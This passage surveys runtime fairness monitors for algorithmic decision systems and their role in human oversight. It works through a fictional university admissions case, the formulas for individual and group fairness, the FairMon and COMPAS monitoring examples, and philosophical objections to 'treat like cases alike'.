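# Judging whether an AI fairness monitor serves human oversight: psychology, philosophy and law

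## What fairness monitors are and what human oversight requires

A decision system is software that turns data about a person into an output, often a number, that somebody then uses to make a decision about that person. Universities, employers and banks use decision systems to score, rank or classify applicants for places, jobs and loans, and courts, visa offices, police forces and landlords use them too. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to watch a decision system and step in when an output is wrong or unfair. The European Union's AI Act requires this role for systems it classes as high-risk. A fairness monitor is separate software meant to help the overseer. It checks the decision system's outputs for unfairness while the system is in use, and issues an alert when an output, or a pattern of outputs, breaks its fairness rule.

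A fairness monitor can work as its designers intended and still not help the overseer. Judging a monitor therefore requires knowing both what it checks and what an overseer needs in order to do the job.

### Audits and monitors

The usual way to check a decision system is to audit it before release. Someone runs it on a fixed dataset, computes a measure of fairness and records the result. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that such an audit assumes the people, the surroundings and the data will not change after the test.

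Hospital data show how that assumption can fail. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered about 1.74 million operations. The gaps in performance between Black and white patients, and between women and men, shifted over the decade. Updating the models, the standard remedy when accuracy declines, restored fairness in some periods and widened the gaps in others. The researchers call the study exploratory, and it concerns predictions about patients rather than decisions about applicants. Still, it gives strong reason to doubt that a single test before release is enough.

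Audits after release have a different defect because they come late. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk more often than white people. The predictions dated from 2013 and 2014, so the analysis came too late to prevent the harm. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors as the solution to this delay. A monitor runs beside the decision system, needs no access to its inner workings, and warns people once the evidence of unfairness is strong enough. Some unfair decisions will still go through while that evidence builds up.

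A monitor only observes. Cano and colleagues contrast it with an enforcer, software that overwrites outputs to keep a fairness measure within set bounds. The monitors discussed here leave the final decision to a person, partly because two similar applicants may differ in some respect that justifies treating them differently, and nobody has managed to list in advance everything that could count as a justification.

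### Fairness to a person and fairness between groups

Monitors use different definitions of fairness. Some check group fairness, which requires a chosen statistic, such as the acceptance rate or the rate of a certain kind of mistake, to be close to equal across groups. Others check individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar outputs and is close to Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike. A system can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. For example, it might accept men and women at the same rate but give two almost identical women very different scores.

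The choice matters to the overseer because it determines what an alert describes. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a group-fairness monitor that plots a rate for each group as decisions come in and warns as soon as the gap passes a threshold. The paper applies it to the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. For Italian and English content, the share of decisions that software made without a human stayed above 90% all month. For German content, it swung widely, often dropping below 80% and approaching 100% at weekends. A regulator could investigate that difference, but a group-fairness alert would be of little use to someone deciding about one applicant, because it describes a pattern without singling out any individual. Patterns can also mislead. A university may seem to disfavour women overall even though each department treats them fairly,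 because men and women apply to different departments.

### The admissions case

The running example for a monitor of individual fairness comes from *Software doping analysis for human oversight* (2024), a journal article by Biewer, Baum and colleagues in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, first released as a preprint in 2023. In the example, a large university uses a decision system to score applicants to its computer science PhD programme. The system receives the position of each applicant's last institution in an official ranking for the subject, their most recent grade average, and their result in a standardised test taken as part of the application. It then outputs a score based on its estimate of how successful the applicant would be as a student.

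Unica, a university employee, oversees the scores one by one. If a score falls below a fixed threshold, she must reject the applicant at once unless she finds something wrong with the score. The university cares especially about fairness, so she has to watch for signs of unfair scoring. In *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter retelling by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, she must decide a case by hand whenever she suspects unfair scoring.

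Without help, Unica would have to search every file for such signs, which would take up much of the time that automatic scoring was supposed to save. She also sees only three inputs and a score, so she can't tell how the system would have scored a slightly different applicant. Straight after each score, her monitor searches for an invented applicant who resembles the real one but whose score differs by more than the fairness rule allows.

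The university and Unica are fictional. Biewer and colleagues call the case a toy example and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real admissions. At the time of writing, they had not yet tested it with people who make admissions decisions.

### Where unfairness can enter

An applicant can suffer unfairness at five points on the way to Unica's decision, and her monitor covers one of them.

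The earliest source of unfairness is in the world, before anyone applies. Biewer and colleagues give the example of girls in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban exclude from education. A woman excluded in this way may never get the degree she would need to apply, and no score will record that. Next, the input data may omit something crucial or combine things that should be kept separate. A grade average, for instance, does not show that an applicant was ill for a year. The decision system can also introduce unfairness, through a faulty algorithm or through training data in which some group barely appears. Unica may then misread the output, for example by treating a two-point difference as meaningful when the system's margin of error is larger. Finally, when she decides, a conscious or unconscious bias may lead her to reject someone whose score was fair and whose file she understood.

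The monitor checks only the decision system, and only for individual fairness, by examining how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. If two applicants with the same three facts get the same score, it flags nothing, even if they earned their grades in very unequal circumstances. So the absence of an alert does not show that the admissions process is fair. Biewer and colleagues warn that users could mistake a failure to find a problem for proof that there is none, and come to trust the system too much.

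An alert about an unfair output does not establish that the final decision was unfair. Suppose a system marks down an applicant with an excellent CV because of age, but the employer fairly rejects the applicant for having forged a diploma. The team still reasonably regards the system's fault as a problem, since the next applicant of that age may have a genuine diploma.

### What an overseer needs

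Knowing what the monitor checks doesn't tell us what Unica can do with it. To judge that, we can use the standard that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask when a human being can be relied on to do that. They answer that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

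Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can overrule or disregard an output and report the problem to the provider. Unica has causal power if the university acts on her corrections. If the admissions office routinely ignores them, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work.

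Epistemic access means knowing that a risk is present, which actions are available, and what each would bring about, though this knowledge need not be perfect. A monitor can help most directly here because, as Baum and colleagues argue, an overseer who cannot tell whether an output is unfair cannot reliably intervene when it is. But an alert gives Unica only part of what she needs to know. She must also understand why the two scores differ, whether the invented applicant is plausible, and what will happen to the real applicant if she overrides the output.

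An overseer has self-control if she can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it through. She can lose it through exhaustion, or because her job is so uneventful that no normal person could keep their mind on it. A monitor might help or harm Unica's self-control. It could spare her from closely reading hundreds of unremarkable files, or it could leave her sitting through long quiet stretches between alerts.

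The last condition, fitting intentions, means wanting to do the job properly. The paper's example of someone who lacks them is a racist who oversees an admissions system and overwrites the outputs that rank people of colour highly. Less extreme cases are probably more common. If Unica's department judged her by the test results of the students she let through, she would have a motive to leave some unfair rejections in place. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which pairs these four conditions with its own advice for interface designers, acknowledges that design may not stop people with bad intentions but says that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

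The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, on the definition Sterz and colleagues adopt. The racist overseer is therefore fully responsible but ineffective. Effectiveness requires all four conditions, so a monitor that improves only Unica's knowledge cannot make her effective if her corrections change nothing or she is too tired to make them.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper does not specify how much of it a given setting requires. The four conditions come from conceptual analysis rather than experiments, and six of the paper's seven authors had worked on Unica's monitor, so the fit between the conditions and the monitor is not independent confirmation. The conditions are still useful for diagnosis because they separate failures that need different repairs. For example, better software will not help an overseer who lacks the power to override the system.

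### Who oversees what

Unica is only one of the people who might watch the university's system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, which the overseer can halt, change or override before they do harm. Unica works here, and so does her monitor.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with how the decision system behaves over many cases. A developer who notices that its scores have drifted can recalibrate, retrain or redesign it.
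- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer at the university could use complaints from applicants to insist on retraining.

Gaube and colleagues class group fairness monitoring as longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks. A tool such as FairMon therefore suits a developer or a compliance officer better than it suits Unica. But the layers depend on one another. Unica can correct the score in front of her but cannot retrain the system, so if her alerts keep pointing to the same fault, she has to be able to pass the problem on. The layers are also roles rather than individuals, and Unica already fills two, since she uses the scores to reject applicants and also oversees them.

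The same paper measures effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. This is a harder test than the four conditions. Even if Unica had the power, knowledge, attention and will, an evaluator would still need evidence that fewer applicants are treated unfairly. The authors warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when an organisation gives its overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

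Psychologists ask whether a monitor helps people catch more unfair outputs and rely on the decision system only as much as they should. Philosophers ask whether the monitor's rule reflects a defensible idea of fairness, and whether an overseer who uses it can rightly be held accountable for the decision. Lawyers ask whether its alerts correspond to anything the law treats as discrimination, and whether using it helps an organisation meet its duties on oversight and personal data.

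## How a monitor decides that an output is unfair

Unica's monitor and FairMon both depend on settings that somebody has to choose in advance, and an evaluator needs to know those settings to interpret an alert.

### The Lipschitz condition

The rule in Unica's monitor extends an older one. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues turned the requirement that similar people receive similar outputs into an inequality. They start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which runs from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are very different. Their decision system gives each person a set of chances rather than a fixed answer. It might, for example, accept one applicant with a probability of 60%. If M(x) stands for the chances that x receives, and D for the difference between two people's chances, the rule is:

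D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

So two applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of acceptance. Mathematicians use the term "Lipschitz condition" for this kind of limit on how fast an output can change.

The rule would be far too strict for a system that outputs only yes or no. Accepting one person with certainty and rejecting another with certainty is a difference of 1, the largest possible, so any fixed cut-off breaks the rule whenever two similar people fall on opposite sides of it.

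A system can satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chances, which would be useless for choosing students. Dwork and colleagues therefore look among the systems that satisfy it for the one that best serves the organisation's aims. They acknowledge that choosing the distance is the hard part. In practice it will be society's best current approximation, and they want it to be public and open to challenge. The inequality works with any distance, so it doesn't determine which measure of similarity is morally right.

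Unica's system outputs a score instead of a set of chances. For such systems, Biewer and colleagues write the condition as:

D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here P(x) is the score that the system gives to x, D is the distance between two scores, and L is a constant that sets how much the scores may differ per unit of distance between the people. The team sees three obstacles to using this rule in a monitor:

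- **It is too rigid.** The permitted difference grows in strict proportion to the distance. A constant large enough to allow a small, harmless step in the scores also allows a much larger step between people who are further apart.
- **It covers irrelevant cases.** The condition applies to every pair of possible inputs, including combinations of facts that no real applicant would have. In practice, what matters is whether the system treats the people who actually applied fairly.
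- **It takes too long to check.** To clear a single applicant, a monitor might have to compare them with every other possible input before Unica makes her decision.

### The fairness contract and the fairness score

Biewer and colleagues replace the constant with a fairness contract, which consists of three settings: how to measure the distance between people (d), how to measure the distance between outputs (D), and how far outputs may differ for a given distance between people (a function, f). A system keeps the contract if the following holds for every real applicant x and every possible input y:

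D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ f(d(x, y))

The function f can take any shape, so the rule no longer has to be proportional. The contract also narrows the check to comparisons in which at least one person really applied. The other person, y, can still be anyone, including an invented applicant, called a synthetic counterpart.

Some synthetic counterparts will be implausible. Biewer and colleagues accept this because they would rather have Unica dismiss an odd comparison than never hear of an unfair score. Baum and colleagues also argue against limiting the monitor to real applicants, because it could then expose unfairness towards one person only if someone with just the right properties happened to apply as well.

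The approach comes from work on diesel cars whose software cheated in emissions tests. In that work, the official test drive was the standard, and a car driven almost the same way as in the test had to pollute almost as little. Admissions has no standard applicant, so each real applicant takes the place of the test drive. For the same reason, the contract should not refer to particular applicants, or the monitor could itself treat people unequally.

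The fairness score is the permitted difference between two outputs minus the actual difference:

F(x, y) = f(d(x, y)) − D(P(x), P(y))

A negative score means the two outputs are further apart than the contract allows, and it triggers an alert. The monitor measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so an alert may concern an applicant who scored too high or too low.

A raw fairness score is hard to interpret, because an excess of 0.05 is serious when the contract permits 0.01 and minor when it permits 0.5. The monitor therefore divides the score by the permitted difference. The normalised score is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they differ by exactly as much as the contract allows. A score of −1 means that they differ by twice the permitted amount, and −2 means three times.

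### A worked example

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the contract with an invented hiring system. Each candidate has five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and skills. The system converts each mark into a subscore of up to 0.2 and adds the subscores to get a total. The distance between two candidates is the square root of the average squared difference between their marks. The distance between two outputs is the difference between their totals.

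Dana, a real candidate, has a skills mark of 0.20 and a mark of 0.5 for everything else. Her total is 0.53. Ravi, a synthetic counterpart, has the same marks except for skills, where his 0.19 is just below the job's minimum. His total is 0.50. The distance between their sets of marks is about 0.0045, and their outputs differ by 0.03.

A second version of the hiring system puts far more weight on skills. It gives Dana 0.67 but gives only 0.49 to Ines, another synthetic counterpart, who matches Dana except for a skills mark of 0.13. Their inputs are about 0.0313 apart, and their outputs differ by 0.18. Biewer and colleagues assume that the small difference in output between Dana and Ravi is acceptable and that the large one between Dana and Ines is unfair.

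No Lipschitz constant L can pass Dana and Ravi while failing Dana and Ines. Dana and Ravi pass only if L is at least about 6.7. At 6.7, Dana and Ines may differ by up to 0.21, so their difference of 0.18 passes too. Dana and Ines fail only if L is below about 5.75, and then Dana and Ravi fail as well.

The example contract uses a function with three parts:

- f(d) = 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01
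- f(d) = 0.001 + 4d for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
- f(d) = 0.001 + 2d for larger distances

The 0.001 keeps the permitted difference above zero, so that the monitor never has to divide by zero. The contract gives these results:

| Pair | Distance between people | Permitted difference | Actual difference | Fairness score | Normalised score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Ravi | 0.0045 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.18 | No |
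| Dana and Ines | 0.0313 | 0.126 | 0.18 | −0.054 | −0.43 | Yes |

The function can also become stricter as two people become less similar. It permits a difference in scores of 0.081 at a distance of 0.010 but only 0.045 at 0.011, so a counterpart who is slightly less similar to Dana must receive a score closer to hers. If the scores differed by 0.06, the more distant pair would trigger an alert and the closer pair would not, which is the reverse of what individual fairness should mean. Biewer and colleagues offer the function only as an illustration, but anyone assessing a real contract should check that the permitted difference never shrinks as the distance grows.

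### The search for a counterpart

Dana's example starts with the counterparts already chosen. In use, the monitor has to find them, and it does so by guided trial and error:

1. It starts with a copy of the real applicant as the current counterpart.
2. It proposes a new counterpart, based on the current one.
3. It runs the decision system on the proposal and computes the fairness score between the proposal and the real applicant. If this is the lowest score so far, it records it.
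4. It either accepts the proposal as the new current counterpart or rejects it and keeps the old one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a time limit, then returns the lowest fairness score it found, together with the counterpart that produced it and that counterpart's output.

For step 4, the monitor uses simulated annealing. It always accepts a proposal that lowers the fairness score. If a proposal raises the score by Δ, the monitor accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β controls how strict the search is. With β at 100, for instance, it would accept a rise of 0.01 about 37% of the time and a rise of 0.05 less than 1% of the time.

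Accepting some worse proposals keeps the search from getting stuck. Similarly, a walker looking for the lowest ground must sometimes go uphill to get out of a hollow and have a chance of reaching a deeper valley beyond the next ridge.

The monitor keeps searching after it finds a breach, because it is looking for the worst case. If it finds no breach, Unica can still use the lowest score to see how close the applicant's treatment came to one.

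"Worst" here means the lowest raw fairness score, because the monitor normalises only at the end. This can make a serious case look mild. Under the example contract, suppose one counterpart, at a distance of 0.005, differs from Dana by 0.09, more than twice the permitted 0.041. Another, at a distance of 0.2, differs by 0.46, where 0.401 is permitted. The distant counterpart has the lower raw score (−0.059 against −0.049), so Unica would see that counterpart, with a normalised score of only −0.15. The close counterpart, with a normalised score of about −1.2, would be much stronger evidence of unfairness.

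The search requires permission to run the decision system on invented applicants, perhaps thousands of times for each real one. A university that runs its own scoring software can arrange this easily, but the monitor may be impractical for one that buys scores from a supplier who charges for each score or limits requests.

### What a negative or positive score proves

A negative score proves that the system broke the contract. The monitor reports two inputs and their outputs, and anyone can run both inputs through the system again, measure the distances and confirm the breach. This proof depends on the system always giving the same output for the same input, which Biewer and colleagues assume. If outputs varied from run to run, a single pair would not be enough to prove a breach.

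A positive score means only that the search found no breach before time ran out. Suppose a system deducts 20 points only when an applicant has a grade average of exactly 2.3 and a test result of exactly 71%. For an applicant with a 2.3 and a 72%, comparison with a hypothetical applicant who scored 71% would expose the fault. But the scores around that combination are normal, so they don't guide the search towards it, and the search will find it only by luck. Computer scientists call such a method sound but not complete, because every breach it reports is real but it can miss others.

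A monitor is less likely to leave an unfair output unflagged if it searches for longer and repeats the search. In their diesel study, Biewer and colleagues ran a similar search 100 times on estimated emissions from one car, with up to 3,000 tries per run, and found no breach. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the car would comply.

Soundness also guarantees only that an alert reflects a real breach of the contract. The alert can still be a false alarm, meaning that the monitor has flagged a fair output, if the contract's distance measure is wrong, the counterpart is implausible, or there is a good reason for the difference. Unica can trust the arithmetic behind an alert, but she still has to judge whether the comparison makes sense.

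### Other ways to compare individuals

Some monitors of individual fairness avoid implausible counterparts by comparing each person with other real people. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every decision a system makes. If the distance between two inputs is within one threshold, the distance between their outputs must be within a second threshold. After each new decision, Clemont returns every earlier case that was similar to the new one but had a different outcome.

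With an exact search, Clemont finds every breach among the cases it has stored. Like Unica's monitor, though, it can't show that the whole system is fair, because two applicants whose cases would reveal a breach may not both have applied yet. Its alerts can also come too late. If the system treats the first of two similar applicants unfairly, the alert appears only when the second one applies, and by then the university may have rejected the first.

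In return, Clemont never has to run the decision system on invented inputs, so nobody can object that the other applicant is unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues report checking times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters. They also found that models trained with the best available methods for treating similar inputs alike still produced many breaches in use. Their tests included image recognition as well as decisions about people, so the result does not show how common such breaches are in admissions.

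In *Unbiasing on the Fly*, Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024) propose a narrower comparison. Their monitor changes only a person's protected grounds, the characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. If changing one flips the outcome, the monitor sends the case to a human reviewer with an explanation. This avoids most of the difficulty of measuring similarity. But it works only if the decision system receives the protected characteristics as inputs. Unica's system receives none, so the monitor would have nothing to change. The proposal is also a concept that Mamman and colleagues had not yet validated.

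### How group monitors measure a gap

Group monitors don't need a distance between people. They need to know which group each person belongs to and which statistic to compare. The simplest choice is the acceptance rate. A system satisfies demographic parity if:

Difference in acceptance rates: |P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

Here A = 1 means that the system accepts the person, G is the person's group, and P(A = 1 | G = 1) is the probability that the system accepts a member of group 1. The threshold ε is the largest gap allowed between the groups' acceptance probabilities. If a university accepts 30% of men and 18% of women, the gap is 0.12, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1.

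A variant called conditional statistical parity compares men and women within the same department, so it still works when they tend to apply to different departments. Someone has to decide beforehand which factors, such as the department, can justify a difference.

For systems that predict something, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, a monitor can compare how often the predictions are wrong. Equalised odds sets two requirements:

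False positives: |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 0)| ≤ ε

True positives: |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 1)| ≤ ε

Ŷ is the prediction and Y is what happened. In the COMPAS case, the false-positive requirement means that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool must have rated about the same share of each group as high-risk. The true-positive requirement is the same, but for people who did reoffend.

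Dwork and colleagues proved that their Lipschitz condition guarantees equal acceptance rates for two groups only if the groups are close overall, as measured by the distance between their members. If one group has lower grades on average, perhaps because its members went to worse schools, a system can treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still accept far fewer people from that group.

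### Small samples and false alarms

A monitor has to estimate the true probabilities in these formulas from the decisions made so far, and early estimates are unreliable. If the first woman to apply is rejected and the first man is accepted, the estimated acceptance rates are 0% for women and 100% for men.

In their work on stream-based monitoring, Baumeister and colleagues handle this by smoothing. They write their monitors in RTLola, a language for stating rules about events as they arrive. The estimate of each rate is:

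(number of acceptances + γ × κ) ÷ (number of applicants + κ)

The prior, γ, is the acceptance rate expected before seeing any data, and the confidence, κ, sets how much weight that expectation gets. A prior of 0.5 with a confidence of 24 works like adding 24 imaginary applicants to each group, half of them accepted. If the first woman is rejected and the first man is accepted, the estimated rates are 48% and 52%, and the gap of 0.04 triggers no alert. As real applicants accumulate, the imaginary ones affect the estimates less.

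The team tested these settings on simulated hiring with a threshold of 0.1. One system accepted half of the men and half of the women, and the monitor raised no alerts. Another accepted half of the men but only a fifth of the women, and the monitor raised alerts constantly from around time point 85. That is quick, but the simulated bias was very large, and a smaller one would take longer to detect. Smoothing also delays alerts about real gaps, because it pulls the estimates for both groups towards the same value.

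In another simulation, of students applying for seminar places, Baumeister and colleagues compared a system designed to even out acceptance rates between men and women with one that drew lots. The difference in alerts depended heavily on the monitor's settings. At a threshold of 0.1 and a confidence of 80, the lottery triggered 187 times as many alerts as the balancing system. At a confidence of 30, it triggered only about six times as many. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose settings that separate the systems clearly. But a lottery favours neither sex, so its alerts reflect gaps that arose by chance, and an overseer who received one would have no bias to correct.

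A smoothed estimate also comes with no measure of how likely it is to be wrong. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) give a running estimate of the bias with a margin of error. Some of these margins have a stated probability of holding at any given moment, and others have a stated probability of holding at all moments at once. A monitor that checks after every decision has many chances to be wrong, so a margin with a 95% chance of holding at any given moment has more than a 5% chance of failing at some point in a long run. If an overseer wants to act on the first alert, whenever it comes, the margin should be the kind that holds at all moments at once.

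### FairMon

FairMon, the 2026 tool by Baumeister and colleagues, builds on this work and makes it easier to use. It adds probabilities to RTLola as a basic operation, so a rule looks much like the formulas above. For COMPAS, this shortened the code for the true-positive half of equalised odds from 30 lines to 13. The team expects people without expertise in monitoring to be able to write such rules, but reports no test with such users.

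A user of FairMon can set a prior and a confidence for smoothing, and can choose whether to compute a rate over the system's whole history or over a recent period, such as the last 30 days. If a system becomes unfair after 10,000 fair decisions, the rate over its whole history will hardly change for a long time. A rate over a recent period shows the change sooner, but it is based on fewer cases, so gaps between groups that arise by chance cause more false alarms.

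The COMPAS run demonstrated the tool on old data, with a threshold of 0.1. The run on Google Play's content moderation, which compared German with other languages, used decisions that platforms must report to a public EU database, so a group monitor can work from outside an organisation without its cooperation. The volume of data is a practical obstacle. Fetching one day of Instagram's decisions, about 5.5 million records, took almost two hours, while fetching only the records that one rule needed, about 380,000, took about eight minutes.

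The moderation result is weak evidence of unfairness. It shows how often software decided without a human, but not whether those decisions were worse for speakers of any language. The language comparison code in the paper's appendix is also nearly a copy of the COMPAS code, so readers can't use it to check how the team computed the rates.

### Waiting for true outcomes

A monitor of acceptance rates can update after every decision, but a monitor of error rates has to wait until it is known whether the prediction was right. For COMPAS, that can take two years, because a defendant may reoffend within weeks, but only after the full two years is it certain that a defendant has not reoffended in that time.

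The 2025 monitor for COMPAS opens a record when the tool rates a defendant. It records the person's group and score, and treats any score above 6 out of 10 as high-risk. It then waits 730 days for a report of a new offence. On the last day, it adds the person to their group's counts and closes the record. Once a day, it compares the groups and raises an alert if the gap exceeds 0.1.

When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the data from 2013 and 2014, the monitor gave no verdict for the first two years, then took less than a month to establish that false-positive rates for Black and white defendants were too far apart. The researchers argue that a two-year delay matters little for a tool that courts use for much longer. That is reasonable for later defendants, but the first alert would have come in early 2015, after COMPAS had rated everyone in the dataset. It would have preceded ProPublica's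 2016 analysis and still come too late to help the people whom that analysis described.

The scores at Unica's university predict success as a PhD student, which takes years to observe among the applicants it admits. The university never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done. An error-rate monitor therefore could not count the mistakes that matter most to Unica, which are the rejections of people who would have succeeded. A monitor of acceptance rates would work from the start, but Unica couldn't tell from it whether a gap reflected mistakes or real differences between the applicants.

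### What each kind of monitor can detect

| Kind of monitor | What it compares | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | When it can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for synthetic counterparts | One applicant with invented, similar applicants | An output too far from that of a similar input, even for the very first applicant | Breaches that the search misses; gaps between groups whose members differ in their inputs | When the search ends, before the overseer decides |
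| Comparison with past cases | One applicant with earlier real applicants | Different outputs for two similar real people | Unfairness to someone who resembles no other applicant | When the second of the two people applies |
| Changed protected characteristics | One applicant with copies that differ only in characteristics such as sex | An outcome that depends on the characteristic itself | Unfairness through other inputs, such as the applicant's university | Before the overseer decides |
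| Acceptance rates (demographic parity) | Shares of each group that the system accepts | A lasting gap between groups | Which individuals the system treated unfairly; whether the gap has a good explanation | After enough decisions |
| Error rates (equalised odds) | Shares of each group that the system misjudges or judges correctly | A system that makes a certain mistake more often for one group | Which rejected applicants would have succeeded; any unfairness before true outcomes arrive | After enough true outcomes, possibly years later |

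## Checking the monitor's idea of fairness

Even if Unica's monitor searches well and calculates correctly, it can still raise the wrong alerts, because its settings contain moral judgements about which applicants are alike. An evaluator has to check those judgements too.

### Like cases and the emptiness objection

In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He writes that everyone agrees awards should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with the status of a free person, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

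In 1982, the legal scholar Peter Westen drew on that disagreement to argue that the rule to treat like cases alike has no content of its own. In his view, people must bring in outside values to determine who is alike, and the rule is then superfluous because those values already settle how to treat each person. Westen wanted to abandon the language of equality.

His critics conceded that the rule cannot settle a case alone, but denied that it is useless. Once a judge has decided that two cases are alike for the purposes of a law, the rule requires her to treat them the same way. Similarly, a fairness monitor checks whether a university follows a judgement of likeness that somebody has already made, but it cannot show that the judgement was right.

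Unica's monitor also checks only half of Aristotle's rule. Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason, but their work covers only the first kind. Their contract sets a maximum difference between two outputs but no minimum. If the system gave an excellent applicant and a very weak one the same score, the monitor would give the pair a normalised fairness score of 1, the best possible.

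### Is one place in a ranking a relevant difference?

In one of the team's examples, Unica's monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, has a score so low that Unica would normally have to reject her. Her synthetic counterpart scores high enough to remain under consideration. He differs from her only in that his university is one place below hers in the official ranking. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university, but not at his, are people of colour. The alert has led her to a possible case of racial discrimination.

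Hardly anyone would say that one place justifies such a gap. But the monitor could flag the gap only because somebody had decided how much a place counts, and that decision has several parts.

The configurer has to decide whether the ranking should count. A university's position may indicate something about the training its students receive, but it may also reflect what their parents could afford or where members of a minority tend to study.

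If the ranking does count, one place must count for something. Suppose the configurer sets the distance between neighbouring universities to zero because nobody can tell them apart. This makes the monitor as strict as possible, because the contract from the hiring example would allow the scores of two people at distance zero to differ by only 0.001. And if one place could never change a score, neither could 500 places, because the score would stay the same at every step. One place should therefore count as a very small relevant difference, which can justify only a very small difference in scores.

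The configurer also has to decide how much ranking places, grades and test results count relative to one another. The hiring example gives all five of its marks equal weight. Even equal weights are a choice, because they make a gap of 0.1 in personality count as much as a gap of 0.1 in skills. An employer looking for a translator would probably want skills to count for more.

It also matters which applicant scores higher. Alexa attended the higher-ranked university, so if rank counts in an applicant's favour, no weight on the ranking could justify giving her the lower score. The contract cannot detect this because its distance measure is the same in both directions. An evaluator could separately test whether improving an applicant's university ranking, grades or test result ever lowers the score.

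People acting in good faith will answer these questions differently. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the similarity of two people as an essentially contested idea, with several meanings that depend on context, and warns that any practical measure of it will probably leave something out. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) goes further and argues that we could use an unbiased test of similarity to build an unbiased decision system, so finding the test is as hard as building the system.

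That seems too pessimistic for a monitor. A university can be confident that Alexa and her counterpart deserve similar scores without knowing what score either deserves, or how to compare two applicants who have little in common. The university's judgements are most reliable for pairs of very similar applicants, so an evaluator should give the most weight to alerts about those pairs.

### Why similar treatment is not enough

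Even a perfect measure of how similar applicants are would not make an admissions system fair. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) imagines a system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It passes the test of treating similar applicants similarly because it treats everyone the same, yet applicants who could have succeeded can rightly complain. In another case, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same large amount for no reason.

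The same thing could happen at Unica's university. If its system took ten points off every score, the differences between applicants and their counterparts would stay the same, so the monitor would raise no new alerts. But the threshold for rejection is fixed, so more applicants would fall below it. A group monitor might miss the problem too. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) objects that a system can treat everybody equally badly and still pass both kinds of measure.

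One could reply that these cases are unjust or harmful rather than unfair. Fleisher answers that we would not want to correct a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) points out that Fleisher leaves open the separate question of whether such cases are discrimination.

Fleisher also denies that similar treatment can define fairness, using the example of two universities. The first university's system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants tend to have less access to preparation. For each university, somebody could construct a distance that counts race as a relevant difference and lets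 the system pass. Telling the two apart requires a moral judgement about when it is fair to consider race, and as in the emptiness objection, that judgement cannot be derived from the idea of similarity.

Some researchers hope to get the missing judgements by asking a panel to compare pairs of people and using the answers to learn the distance between them. Averaging many answers removes random errors but not a bias that most of the panel shares, and Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on biases that people don't know they have. A learned distance could therefore give the monitor the same prejudice it is supposed to catch.

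Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. Suppose two college applicants, Bridget and Claire, both have a grade average of 3.8 and a score of 1300 on the SAT, an American admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, although Claire's application is clearly better than before.

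Suppose we express this as distances from an ideal applicant, with Bridget at x, Claire at y before the retake, and Claire at z after it. The committee's indecision means that x = y and x = z, but Claire's improvement means that z < y. No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions.

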